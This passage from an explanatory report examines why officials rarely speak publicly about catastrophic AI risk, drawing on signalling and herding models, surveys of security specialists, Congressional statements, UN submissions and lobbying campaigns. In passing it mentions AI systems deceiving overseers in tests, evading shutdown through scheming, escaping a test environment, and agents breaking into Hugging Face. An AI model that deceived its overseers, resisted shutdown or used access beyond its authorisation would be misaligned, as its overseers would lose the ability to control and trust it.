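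Morris's model fits AI less well than it first appears to. It guarantees silence only when the present question matters little compared with later ones, and it is hard to think of a later question that matters more than human extinction. An official who thought her speech would settle the matter should therefore give it. The model predicts her silence only if she expects this particular speech to settle nothing and is waiting for a better occasion, or if she wants a promotion. Both are plausible, but an official who always saves her credibility for a more important meeting may never use it.

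The model also assumes that everybody knows which way the bad adviser is biased. If listeners suspected some advisers of playing the danger down, perhaps to please AI companies, saying "not serious" would also put an adviser's reputation at risk. Morris shows that honesty can then survive when there are only two possible messages. With more than two, speakers favour the middle ones. Honesty can also survive if the adviser can prove what she saw. The model therefore applies better to an adviser's personal judgement that AI will escape human control than to a test in which an AI system deceived its overseers, because she can hand over the test results.

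Fear for their reputation sometimes makes alarmists hold back, and what advisers say helps a listener identify the alarmists. These gains can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, so Morris did not conclude that listeners should ignore reputation. A department that never held a false alarm against anyone would hear more true warnings, along with many more that were worthless.

### Copying the first colleague

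An official may also worry about looking stupid. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who care about their reputation in the job market will sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore their own good information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment of the same title, restated and corrected the model.

This version uses officials and invented numbers. Half of all officials are good judges of evidence and half are bad ones, and nobody, including the officials themselves, knows which are which. Good judges read the evidence correctly 80 percent of the time and bad judges 50 percent, so any one reading has a 65 percent chance of being right. Everyone begins by thinking there is a 40 percent chance that the AI danger is serious. A director reads the evidence, finds it reassuring, and says so. Anyone listening then lowers their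 estimate to 26 percent.

Her deputy has also read the evidence and found it alarming. His reading and the director's cancel out, so he is back to thinking there is a 40 percent chance that the risk is serious. He wants people to think he is a good judge, so he gives the answer more likely to prove right and agrees with the director that the risk is not serious. He would also have agreed if his own reading had been reassuring, so a third official learns nothing from his answer, reasons the same way and agrees too. A hundred officials can agree in this way on the basis of one person's reading.

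Scharfstein and Stein thought that copying required a further assumption, that good judges tend to make the same mistakes because they all see part of the same truth, while bad judges' mistakes are scattered. Being wrong in company then looks better than being wrong alone, which Moreno de Barreda, in her lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, calls sharing the blame. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that copying happens without this assumption, except when the starting odds have one exact value, and that it is certain to happen eventually if enough people decide in turn. Shared mistakes make the copying stronger. Officials who work on AI probably do share mistakes, because they often read the same reports and listen to the same scientists.

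The model works badly if the truth never comes out. Fund managers get results every quarter, but an official who calls extinction unlikely may never find out whether she was right, so she has less reason to risk an unusual view in the hope of being proved right. Officials also don't speak one at a time in a fixed order or start with equal standing. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) identifies conditions in which financial intermediaries with good reputations gather their own information and those with poor reputations copy. If the same is true in government, officials with well-established reputations for good judgement are best placed to speak first about AI.

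### Waiting for others to speak

Many people will say something risky once enough others have said it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) illustrates this with riots. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before he will. Somebody with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while a respectable citizen might need to see 80 others join first.

To illustrate, his example can be cut down to ten officials whose thresholds for talking about AI extinction run from 0 to 9. The official with threshold 0 speaks first, which leads the one with threshold 1 to speak, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the official with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the official with threshold 0 would still speak, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would need at least two others to have spoken already.

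The two groups have average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6, so a survey of attitudes would find no difference between them. But a newspaper would describe one government as alarmed and the other as calm except for one eccentric official. Granovetter made the same point about reports of riots, and warned against inferring individuals' views from a group's behavior.

A small change in people's thresholds, meaning how many others must act before they will, can decide whether a crowd riots. Granovetter took 100 people whose thresholds were normally distributed around 25 and varied the spread. With a narrow spread, hardly anyone riots, and as the spread widens, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. He also imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city with equal numbers of people at every threshold. A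 crowd has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody who will start, and a 14 percent chance of containing one starter and nobody ready to follow. Just over half of the crowds would therefore produce one rioter or none, while others would produce a large riot. Two committees drawn from the same parliament could differ as much, and an ordinary reshuffle might start or stop a wave of speeches.

It also matters who the earlier speakers are. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined, and one person will join only once 50 percent have. He stays out if he counts everyone equally. But if he knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of those have joined, and he counts each friend double, the weighted share is 52.5 percent and he joins. A legislator may likewise care much more about three colleagues from her own party than about thirty from the other side.

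The theory's main difficulty is that nobody can see a person's threshold before they act, and afterwards it is easy to invent one that fits. Granovetter describes one proper test, by a doctoral student, David Dozier. Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning, estimating thresholds from 18 villages and predicting the other five. His predictions beat ordinary methods only when the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and some of the information behind the estimates could not have been collected beforehand. The theory is also of little interest where people act without regard to each other.

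Officials have choices that rioters lack. They can hint at a risk with a line about "serious long-term challenges" that a friendly listener will understand. Some might also join a cause when 50 percent of their peers support it and leave when 90 percent do, once it has become another party's slogan. Granovetter allows for people like this but needs a more complicated model to describe them.

A person's threshold for joining in does not show what that person believes. Granovetter cites the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing was right or especially want to do it, but would lose status if they held back. An official who gives the twentieth speech about superintelligence may be following the others for similar reasons.

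### Misjudging what colleagues think

The ten officials could see who had spoken, but not how many of the others privately agreed. An official's belief about what her colleagues believe is a second-order belief. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people in a group share a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do.

Miller's (2023) review, *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, describes a study published in 1931 in which Daniel Katz found that most white fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities. They consistently voted to keep them out because each believed that most of the others objected. Miller's own experiments with Cathy McFarland dealt with a situation closer to a government briefing. Students who are lost in a lecture don't ask questions for fear of seeming stupid, and when they see that nobody else is asking,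 they conclude that everyone else understands. People in a briefing on AI could easily make the same mistake, each taking the others' calm as a sign that there is nothing to worry about.

People also misjudge what others think when the most visible people are unrepresentative. Prison guards thought other guards were less sympathetic to prisoners than they themselves were, partly because the most hardline guards had appointed themselves spokesmen. Surveys have found that people in many countries similarly underestimate how concerned others are about climate change. Some of the best-known people who worry about AI expect near-certain doom. An official who sees no one else with moderate worries may conclude that she is alone in having them.

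People often assume that others think as they do, so a worried official who spends her time with worried researchers may instead overestimate how many colleagues agree with her.

Officials can hide their views by staying silent, but they can also publicly express views they don't hold. The economist Timur Kuran called this second behavior "preference falsification", and in 1989 he used the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. An official who privately worries about AI but laughs along at a joke about killer robots is doing this in a small way.

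Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, put these ideas into one mathematical model. A group has an old norm and a new one. Each person can support the new norm (x = 1), support the old one (x = −1) or say nothing (x = 0), and picks whichever gives the highest value of

u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx.

Here b is the benefit of the new norm and c is what a person loses by saying anything at all. Her own attitude, y, runs from −1 for the old norm to 1 for the new, and ỹ is what she thinks the average attitude is. The weight k₁ measures how much she minds acting against her own view, and k₂ measures how much she cares about other people's views. Saying nothing always scores 0.

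Suppose the new norm is "talk openly about catastrophic AI risk", and an official is fairly worried (y = 0.5) but thinks her colleagues are dismissive (ỹ = −0.5). These numbers are also invented. With b at 0, c at 0.2 and both weights at 0.5, speaking and publicly dismissing the danger both score −0.2, so she says nothing. If she learns that her colleagues are as worried as she is, speaking scores 0.3 and she speaks. But if she still thinks they are dismissive and cares three times as much about their opinion, dismissing the danger scores 0.3, and she does so publicly despite her own worry.

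Gavrilets and colleagues simulated 10,000 people who adjust their attitudes and their beliefs about others after each round. They found that pluralistic ignorance can appear even if everybody speaks up honestly, because private attitudes change faster than beliefs about other people's attitudes. The gap between the two grows, peaks and then shrinks, while preference falsification falls steadily from the start. The gap is larger but closes sooner in what they call loose cultures, which tolerate dissent, than in tight ones, where dissent is penalized. They had countries in mind, but a disciplined ministry is probably tighter than a legislature in the same country.

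The model has not been fitted to data, and the user sets the benefit of the new norm. With AI, people disagree about whether more talk about extinction would be a benefit. In the main version, everybody also observes everybody else, which leaves out the loud minorities that Miller emphasises. When Gavrilets and colleagues had people in the model observe mainly their own circle, small pockets of ignorance could last indefinitely.

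None of this applies if most officials really think the danger is negligible. Their silence would then reflect their views accurately, and a worried official would be right to feel alone. Finding out would require asking officials in confidence both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe.

### Anonymity, cover and sudden change

The models suggest different remedies, so evidence about what gets officials talking is also evidence about why they were quiet.

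| Source of the silence | Anonymity | Cover from respected authorities | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of looking like an alarmist (Morris) | Honest officials speak, and so do alarmists | Helps by showing that sound people say it too | Possible once audiences expect sound people to speak |
| Fear of looking stupid (Scharfstein and Stein) | Helps most if officials give their views before hearing others | Officials copy the authority, whether it is worried or dismissive | Likely, since little evidence supports the agreement |
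| Waiting for numbers (Granovetter) | Does little unless somebody publishes a count | One trusted speaker can fill a gap in the chain | Everyone or almost no one, depending on small differences |
| Misjudging colleagues (Gavrilets and colleagues) | Lowers the cost of speaking, especially in strict institutions | Helps if it corrects beliefs about what colleagues think | Likely after private views have been moving for a while |

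Anonymity shows the difference between Morris's model and Granovetter's most clearly. An unnamed official who tells a reporter that she is frightened of AI avoids the penalty in Morris's model, but the reporter can't check whether she is an alarmist. A colleague who is waiting for three named officials to speak can't count her either. Granovetter gives the example of family planning, where women who had adopted it kept quiet, so others didn't know that their own thresholds had been passed and did nothing. A published anonymous poll of officials protects the people who answer and still shows everyone else how many of them are worried.

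Authorities who speak first can make it safer for officials to raise a risk, but they can also mislead them. If officials copy whoever speaks first, a statement by famous scientists will spread concern that is no better informed than the officials' earlier silence. The rush of demands in Congress in September 2026, after the warning from Anthropic's staff, could have come from officials who had been waiting for others to speak. It could also have come from officials copying one another, from politicians jumping on a bandwagon, as Weaver describes, or from people who learned something new and changed their minds. Private interviews from before September would help distinguish these explanations, because officials who had been waiting for others to speak should already have been worried.

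Agreement that rests on copying is easy to overturn. In the example with the director and her deputy, the deputy was at 40 percent and would have spoken above 50. Public evidence weaker than his own private reading would have been enough to persuade him to speak, along with everyone behind him who had found the evidence alarming. Concern that spread through copying could collapse just as easily after a reassuring finding.

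Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that opinion is probably about to change suddenly if the gap between what people think and what they believe others think is growing while silence is not. Spotting this takes repeated surveys, since a single one can't show whether the gap is opening or closing. An easier test follows from Morris's model, in which good advisers always tell the truth in the last round because they have no future advice to protect. If fear for their influence is what keeps officials quiet about AI, those about to retire, including the alarmists, should be noticeably franker than colleagues of the same rank with ten years to go.

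## What officials say in private, in public and instead

The models of silence assume that some officials worry about AI more than they admit. Since 2025, researchers and campaigners have collected a fair amount of evidence about what officials believe in private and what they say in public, but almost never both for the same officials.

### What security officials say in confidence

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 specialists in American national security. The researchers ran it for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and kept every answer confidential. About 87 percent of the respondents worked for the US government or had done so, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and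 people who had run parts of the National Security Council staff.

The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. The middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes one of the survey's leaders telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control in that time, although the median respondent thought it probably wouldn't.

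"Outside human control" is also a looser phrase than loss of control in the strict sense. It might cover an agent that escaped from a test and operated freely on the internet for a weekend. Respondents seem to have read it loosely, since they gave much lower estimates of disaster. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within fifty years below 1 percent.

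IST gave most prominence to a different number, that 61 percent of respondents rated the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That percentage covers only the 56 of 111 respondents who gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents 34 people. Twenty-five of them put the risk in a higher band than their limit, and nine put both in the same band, so it is unclear which was larger. IST headed one chart with the claim that "most experts" rated the risk above their limit, but only 45 percent of the 56 did. Even so, it is striking that so many people who work on national security think their country is running too high a risk.

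The sample was not random. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 each. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported the project and was a partner in it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably over-represented people who already thought AI was important. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have felt some pressure to sound sensible. But the survey closed before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so that incident can't explain the worry.

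IST's survey was designed to measure beliefs, so it can't show whether respondents say the same things at work. But the answers are relevant to substitution, which means raising a more accepted risk in place of the one that worries the speaker most. When IST asked for the top three AI threats to US national security, 72 percent of respondents picked misuse by adversaries, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next with 51 percent. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI, which was the leading answer most similar to loss of control, got 39 percent.

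Many officials who talk publicly about misuse, such as bioweapons, are probably saying what worries them most rather than hiding a fear of superintelligence. The respondents to IST's question had no reputation to protect, and most of them still put misuse near the top. But the question asked about threats to the United States, which naturally makes people think of an enemy. Loss of control might have ranked higher if IST had asked about threats to humanity.

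IST also asked what the security community most misunderstands about AI. Respondents complained that their colleagues underestimate how fast AI is improving, and that the government lacks technical staff and depends on companies for information. Fear of ridicule was not among the seven themes IST found in the answers, although the question was unlikely to prompt people to mention it.

### On the record in Congress

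Legislators leave a much larger public record. *What Washington says about AGI* (2026), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI, summarises what members of Congress have said about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The writer used one AI model to search the web for every member's statements on AI and another to score them. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members came across as taking AGI seriously.

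Five of those 20 are Republicans who are on the list only because they fear that China will win the AI race, not that people will lose control of AI. One of them, Nancy Mace, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Two Democrats were blunter about the technology. Ted Lieu said AI could "destroy the world, literally". Brad Sherman compared the arrival of a more intelligent species to our ancestors' meeting with the Neanderthals, which he noted "did not work out so well for the Neanderthals".

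Scores from an AI model are noisy, though the writer checked the quotes and found few errors. More importantly, a web search can't find what members say in private, so it can't show whether a quiet member is frightened of AGI or has never thought about it.

Three of the most worried members of Congress have technical training. Bill Foster is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. Understanding AI may make people more afraid of it, or technical credentials may let them voice their fears without being called cranks.

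The members who do speak often quote someone else. Debbie Wasserman Schultz pointed out that people who helped create AI call it an existential threat. Beyer named Geoffrey Hinton and said that even a one in 1,000 chance was too much to ignore. In Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Senator Sanders, the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, starts from what the heads of AI companies themselves admit. An official who cites a Nobel laureate is reporting the laureate's concern, so critics can't ridicule the official without also ridiculing the laureate.

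Asking a question is also safer than making a claim. At a roundtable that Carrier Management (2026) covered in April, Representative Eli Crane told the experts he recognised that "AI is not going anywhere", then asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". One panellist answered that he didn't think AI was going to kill us. The question let Crane raise the risk directly without saying he believed in it.

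### What people told the United Nations

The UN spent the first half of 2026 consulting governments, companies, campaigners and academics before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. IT-Online (2026) reported that it received more than 1,500 written submissions. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, includes a count of the risks named in 1,534 of them. "Cyber" appeared in 518 submissions, about a third. Only 32 discussed biological risks, 15 mentioned "superintelligence", 15 mentioned "artificial general intelligence", and one contained the word "takeover".

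CeSIA had searched for exact words, and a reader of the essay objected that people can describe a danger without using them. The reader had an AI model go through every submission and found 108, or 7 percent, that raised loss of control or something similar. Some came from official bodies. The African Union wrote that AI systems might use "deception and scheming" to avoid shutdown, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute warned about tipping points after which regulation would come too late. CeSIA's head replied that only about nine submissions, or under 1 percent, went as far as raising extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

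Seven percent is probably the fairer figure for loss of control, and it is still low. But self-censorship doesn't follow from the low numbers, though the CeSIA essay treats them as evidence of it. Some people wrote to the UN about other things because they had considered existential risk and rejected it, or because they had different priorities, and they don't appear to have been holding back. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, hoped for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat", because she regards AI as a product whose makers should be liable for it. CCG (2026), a research centre in Delhi, wanted the UN to move beyond frontier risks such as nuclear and biological weapons towards cybersecurity, human rights and democracy, and to pay attention to the badly treated workers who label data for AI companies.

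UN officials have written cautiously about existential risk from AI. In its *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, complained that an earlier UN report on AI had mentioned the risk only indirectly and with reservations, and had omitted it in several places where it belonged. The institute considered the risk a mainstream concern. A committee writing for nearly 200 governments has to satisfy the ones that disagree, so its caution may reflect their views more than its members' fears for their own reputations.

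### What British lawmakers signed

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has run the most direct test of whether politicians will say they are worried. Its staff explain the danger to lawmakers one by one, then ask them to support a public statement. When the campaign began in December 2024, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement about extinction from AI. People told ControlAI that no lawmaker would ever sign wording that strong.

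García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties. A little over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three of the lawmakers publicly supported the campaign.

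A year later, lgonza and a co-author (2026) put the rate at 48.5 percent of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it, and counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. If the two rates measure the same thing, lawmakers briefed later must have signed more often than the first group. People may be more willing to speak once enough others have spoken, but ControlAI may also have improved its pitch, or AI may have given people more to worry about.

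Both accounts come from people who want the campaign to succeed. García Martínez works for ControlAI, and lgonza and the co-author belong to a volunteer community that works with it. They let ControlAI comment on their draft. ControlAI chooses which politicians to approach, and the politicians choose whether to meet, so those who do are probably more curious about AI than their colleagues. The 125 signatories made up just under 9 percent of the parliamentarians in the legislatures concerned. The campaign mostly approaches backbenchers, who can sign things that a minister would need permission to sign.

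The statement they signed opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ends by calling for binding regulation. A signatory therefore makes a claim about security and supports a policy, but passes on other people's warning about extinction, and could refer anyone who challenged her to the Nobel Prize winners.

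García Martínez does the same in her briefings. If she says that AI could cause extinction, politicians ask her how, and a young policy adviser doesn't have the standing to persuade them. So she hands them the 2023 extinction statement and lets them read the names, and some are surprised to find Bill Gates there. She notices that politicians almost never call an idea stupid, even when they think it is, and she counts only what they do, such as signing, making introductions or hosting an event.

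The prediction that nobody would sign was badly wrong, which is some of the best evidence that people overestimate how much speaking out will hurt them. It is weaker evidence that the signatories had been privately worried all along. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, so most of them seem to have become worried only weeks before they signed.

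### Raising something else instead

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner with an unnamed elected official. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, had encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest suggested that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

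At that dinner the advocates misjudged the official, and so it was they who raised a safer-sounding risk instead. The clearest admissions of doing this also come from advocates. CeSIA's head writes that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss extinction freely with him obscure the subject in public. He now regrets that his own organisation took the page about risks off its website on someone's advice.

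He also describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI. The submission referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" but named none, not even cyberattacks. The groups wanted it to gain them access to officials, and feared that senior officials would throw it away without reading the rest if it named a risk they didn't believe in. CeSIA argued for naming the risks and, after two weeks of deliberation, sent its own submission. This is a very rare case of self-censorship with both a written text and a stated reason, but the groups had a sensible aim and were not officials.

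An American advocate who had between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff in mid-2023 put loss of control in a longer list of dangers and usually didn't emphasise it, though he later decided that it deserved more explanation. If many advocates do this, officials will hear about bioweapons and cyberattacks from people who are most afraid of loss of control, and may reasonably conclude that even the experts aren't very worried about superintelligence.

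The evidence about officials is weaker because few of them explain their choices. According to the CeSIA essay, the G7 group of rich democracies prioritized child safety among AI risks in 2026, and its ministers' declaration mentioned cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but not loss of control. The essay treats this as a gap, but a minister might answer that children are already being harmed and that all seven governments could agree to protect them.

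Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. "Security" is easier to defend in a budget meeting, and people worried about loss of control took the change as a retreat. But a cabinet minister could still raise that risk in public. In the same month the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told an audience of defence officials at the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He cited the International AI Safety Report, much as members of Congress cite Hinton.

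A hearing on a more acceptable subject, such as competition with China, can also give officials a way to raise the risk of losing control of AI. In 2025 a House committee held one titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* relays an account of the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opening with a clip from *The Matrix* to warn of a rogue AI army. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda asking whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country's mistake could set loose an AI that everyone would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that what they had heard had "scared the hell out of" many members.

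Some lawmakers have raised AI risks through cybersecurity, without needing to start with extinction. In Britain, Alex Sobel and other MPs tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in March 2026 that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also require a report that considers superintelligence as a threat to national security. In Washington, lawmakers worried after a series of cyber incidents that developers were losing control of their models, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

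Interest in cyberattacks doesn't always lead officials to consider loss of control. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed governments, the head of CeSIA hoped that ministers' advisers would go on to ask about loss of control. In his meetings they became more interested in cyberattacks but didn't take that next step, and some asked whether the whole thing was hype. If that is typical, advocates who talk about cyberattacks instead of loss of control will get policy only on cybersecurity.

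### Does softening backfire?

Soares thinks that talking about other things instead of extinction does active harm. He argues that people are very good at picking up shame, so an adviser who seems embarrassed about extinction teaches the listener that the subject is embarrassing. Changing the subject also takes up meeting time and can make the listener suspicious.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, it began when an acquaintance of the blog's author spoke plainly to a state senator about AI risk. She had worked out her pitch in the car on the way, and a few months later she heard that he had taken it to heart. Soares says the bill more or less asked AI companies for annual safety reports. The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it.

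One of the people who drafted the bill, a friend of Soares, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been watered down a little more, but Soares thought it had been too timid. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Soares inferred that politicians had taken the bill for ordinary business regulation. He reasoned that somebody who really expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual paperwork, and that people could tell something was "fishy".

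There is some support for this. A supporter of the bill thought it was fairly modest and was surprised by the uproar, which he attributed partly to opponents seeing it as a first step towards shutting down AI development. Opponents did suspect a hidden agenda, but a bill that openly aimed to stop companies building superintelligence would have confirmed their suspicion.

One commenter on Soares's post made roughly that argument. He thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and he couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors lobbying against it certainly wouldn't have. He also thought opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable, which would mean courage had little to do with it. Soares mostly conceded the political point. He replied that he had wanted a bill shaped openly around the extinction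 threat, and he recalled saying at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but more likely to improve the public conversation.

Another advocate who had lobbied in Washington reported that mentioning a ban or pause on superintelligence research to congressional staff tended to bring "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". People often cite this as an argument against bluntness, but the staff were reacting to a proposed remedy, and an official can take a danger seriously and still think a worldwide halt is hopeless. ControlAI had much more success in Britain, where it was blunt about the danger and asked for binding regulation. So Soares may be right about how to describe the risk even if the advocate is right about what to ask for.

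Soares also cites as evidence the reception of his book, which is very blunt. Before publication, he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. His friend from SB 1047 admitted being surprised. Most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book privately. None of the members of Congress who did so would endorse it publicly.

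Members who praise a book privately but won't be quoted are the closest example here of the silence that the models describe. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because politicians are polite to authors and avoid endorsing books on any subject, let alone one with that title. Soares couldn't publish the details of his private conversations, so readers have to take his word for how warm the praise was. He also concedes that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

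Some readers objected that they talk about AI-assisted bioweapons because they care about them. Soares suggested they ask themselves whether they would still say bioweapons should come first if the whole world already agreed that the race to superintelligence was insane. The question separates people who sincerely hold that view from people who choose the topic for how it will be received. Officials would do well to ask it of themselves, though outsiders can't verify their answers.

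### Fear and its rivals

Officials may keep quiet about catastrophic AI risk for at least seven reasons, and several can apply to the same person. The reasons lead to different predictions.

| Reason for silence | What the official would say in confidence | What should get the official talking |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of ridicule | She is worried and thinks colleagues would laugh | Respected people saying it first |
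| Disbelief | The danger is negligible | New evidence about AI |
| Ignorance | She has no settled view | A briefing, whoever else has signed up |
| Too few staff | It may matter, but other things come first | A researcher, or a speech she can use |
| Party line | She is worried, but her leaders would object | A new line or a new leader |
| Donors | She is worried, but it would cost her money | Retirement, or another source of funds |
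| Rivalry with China | She is worried, but slowing down would be worse | A way to bind China too |

There is a lot of evidence that some officials don't raise AI risks because they don't know the argument for them, rather than because they are hiding their belief in it. One British staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptable, because that is a board's job. CeSIA's head estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he met at international meetings didn't know that serious people saw a big problem.

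Lack of time explains much of the ignorance. British MPs typically have three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents, and some peers have none. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, asks readers to picture a senior policymaker who has spent the morning on a land war, rising prices, a possible clash between America and China and seventeen groups planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD says that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone may die. The policymaker could end the meeting because of a full diary or because the visitor sounds mad. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote this partly to warn people on his own side, who often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound".

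Disbelief must also explain much of officials' silence about extinction. In a confidential survey, most of IST's respondents put the chance of extinction below 1 percent, and twenty thought AI would never go from matching humans to far exceeding them. If specialists who volunteered for a long questionnaire about AI think this, the average official is unlikely to be very worried.

Party discipline is a weaker explanation for which AI risks officials raise. By the middle of 2026, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed compulsory testing of advanced AI for loss of control while his own party's administration was moving in the opposite direction. However, the members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats, so the party line may matter more for the strongest statements.

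Industry has better access to officials than people who warn about extinction do. lgonza and the co-author counted 530 meetings between British ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They note that the comparison is skewed because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. In 530 meetings, companies could easily shape what ministers think is important without anyone feeling embarrassed or bought. To show that donors buy silence, a researcher would need to find members who became more or less outspoken as their donations changed.

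Rivalry with China is the reason officials state most openly. When asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese AI. He answered without laughing at the premise or avoiding it, which suggests that for some officials China is a real argument against acting as well as a convenient way to change the subject.

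Fear of ridicule therefore explains less of officials' silence than campaigners usually claim. The wrong prediction about British signatures, the private praise for Soares's book and the habit of quoting Nobel laureates all point to fear, but each has another possible explanation. ControlAI's results are particularly hard to interpret because its briefings teach politicians facts they didn't know and also show them a list of eminent people who agree, which would reduce their fear.

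ControlAI could test fairly cheaply whether politicians decline to sign because they don't know the facts or because they fear for their reputation. It could give every politician the same facts, and show a randomly chosen half the list of eminent names and the parliamentarians who have already signed. If both groups signed equally often, ignorance would have been the main obstacle. If the politicians who saw the names signed much more often, they had probably been worried about their reputation, although some would have taken the names as evidence that the danger is real. To tell these apart, ControlAI could also ask politicians for their views anonymously. Those who are convinced but afraid would probably say so there and still decline to sign.

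## Whether audiences punish the speaker

Some officials keep quiet about catastrophic AI risk because they expect their audience to think less of them for raising it. They may be wrong. When a senator says that AI might kill everyone, listeners can agree that the risk exists, care enough about it to change how they vote, and trust the senator more or less than before. Pollsters routinely ask whether people agree and occasionally ask how much they care, but they rarely ask whether people trust the speaker more or less, which is what a nervous official most needs to know.

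### Agreeing that the risk exists

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll released on 30 September 2026, found that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of all adults, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. An official who saw only those numbers might conclude that there was little to fear in raising this risk.

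But the question was easy to say yes to. A danger that "could potentially" threaten survival doesn't have to be likely, and people can be concerned about a disaster they don't expect, such as a house fire, because it would be so terrible. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the online magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. Only 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction. The two polls covered slightly different groups, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the months between them. Even so, most of the 46-point gap probably comes from one poll asking whether people were concerned and the other asking whether they thought extinction was likely.

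Polls with other wordings got results in between. In March 2026 YouGov asked whether people were concerned that a technology, not specifically AI, would cause the end of the human race, and 41 percent were. About 14 percent of YouGov's respondents were neither concerned nor unconcerned, compared with 2 percent of Quinnipiac's, so some of Quinnipiac's "somewhat concerned" may be people who had no real view but picked the nearest answer. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk.

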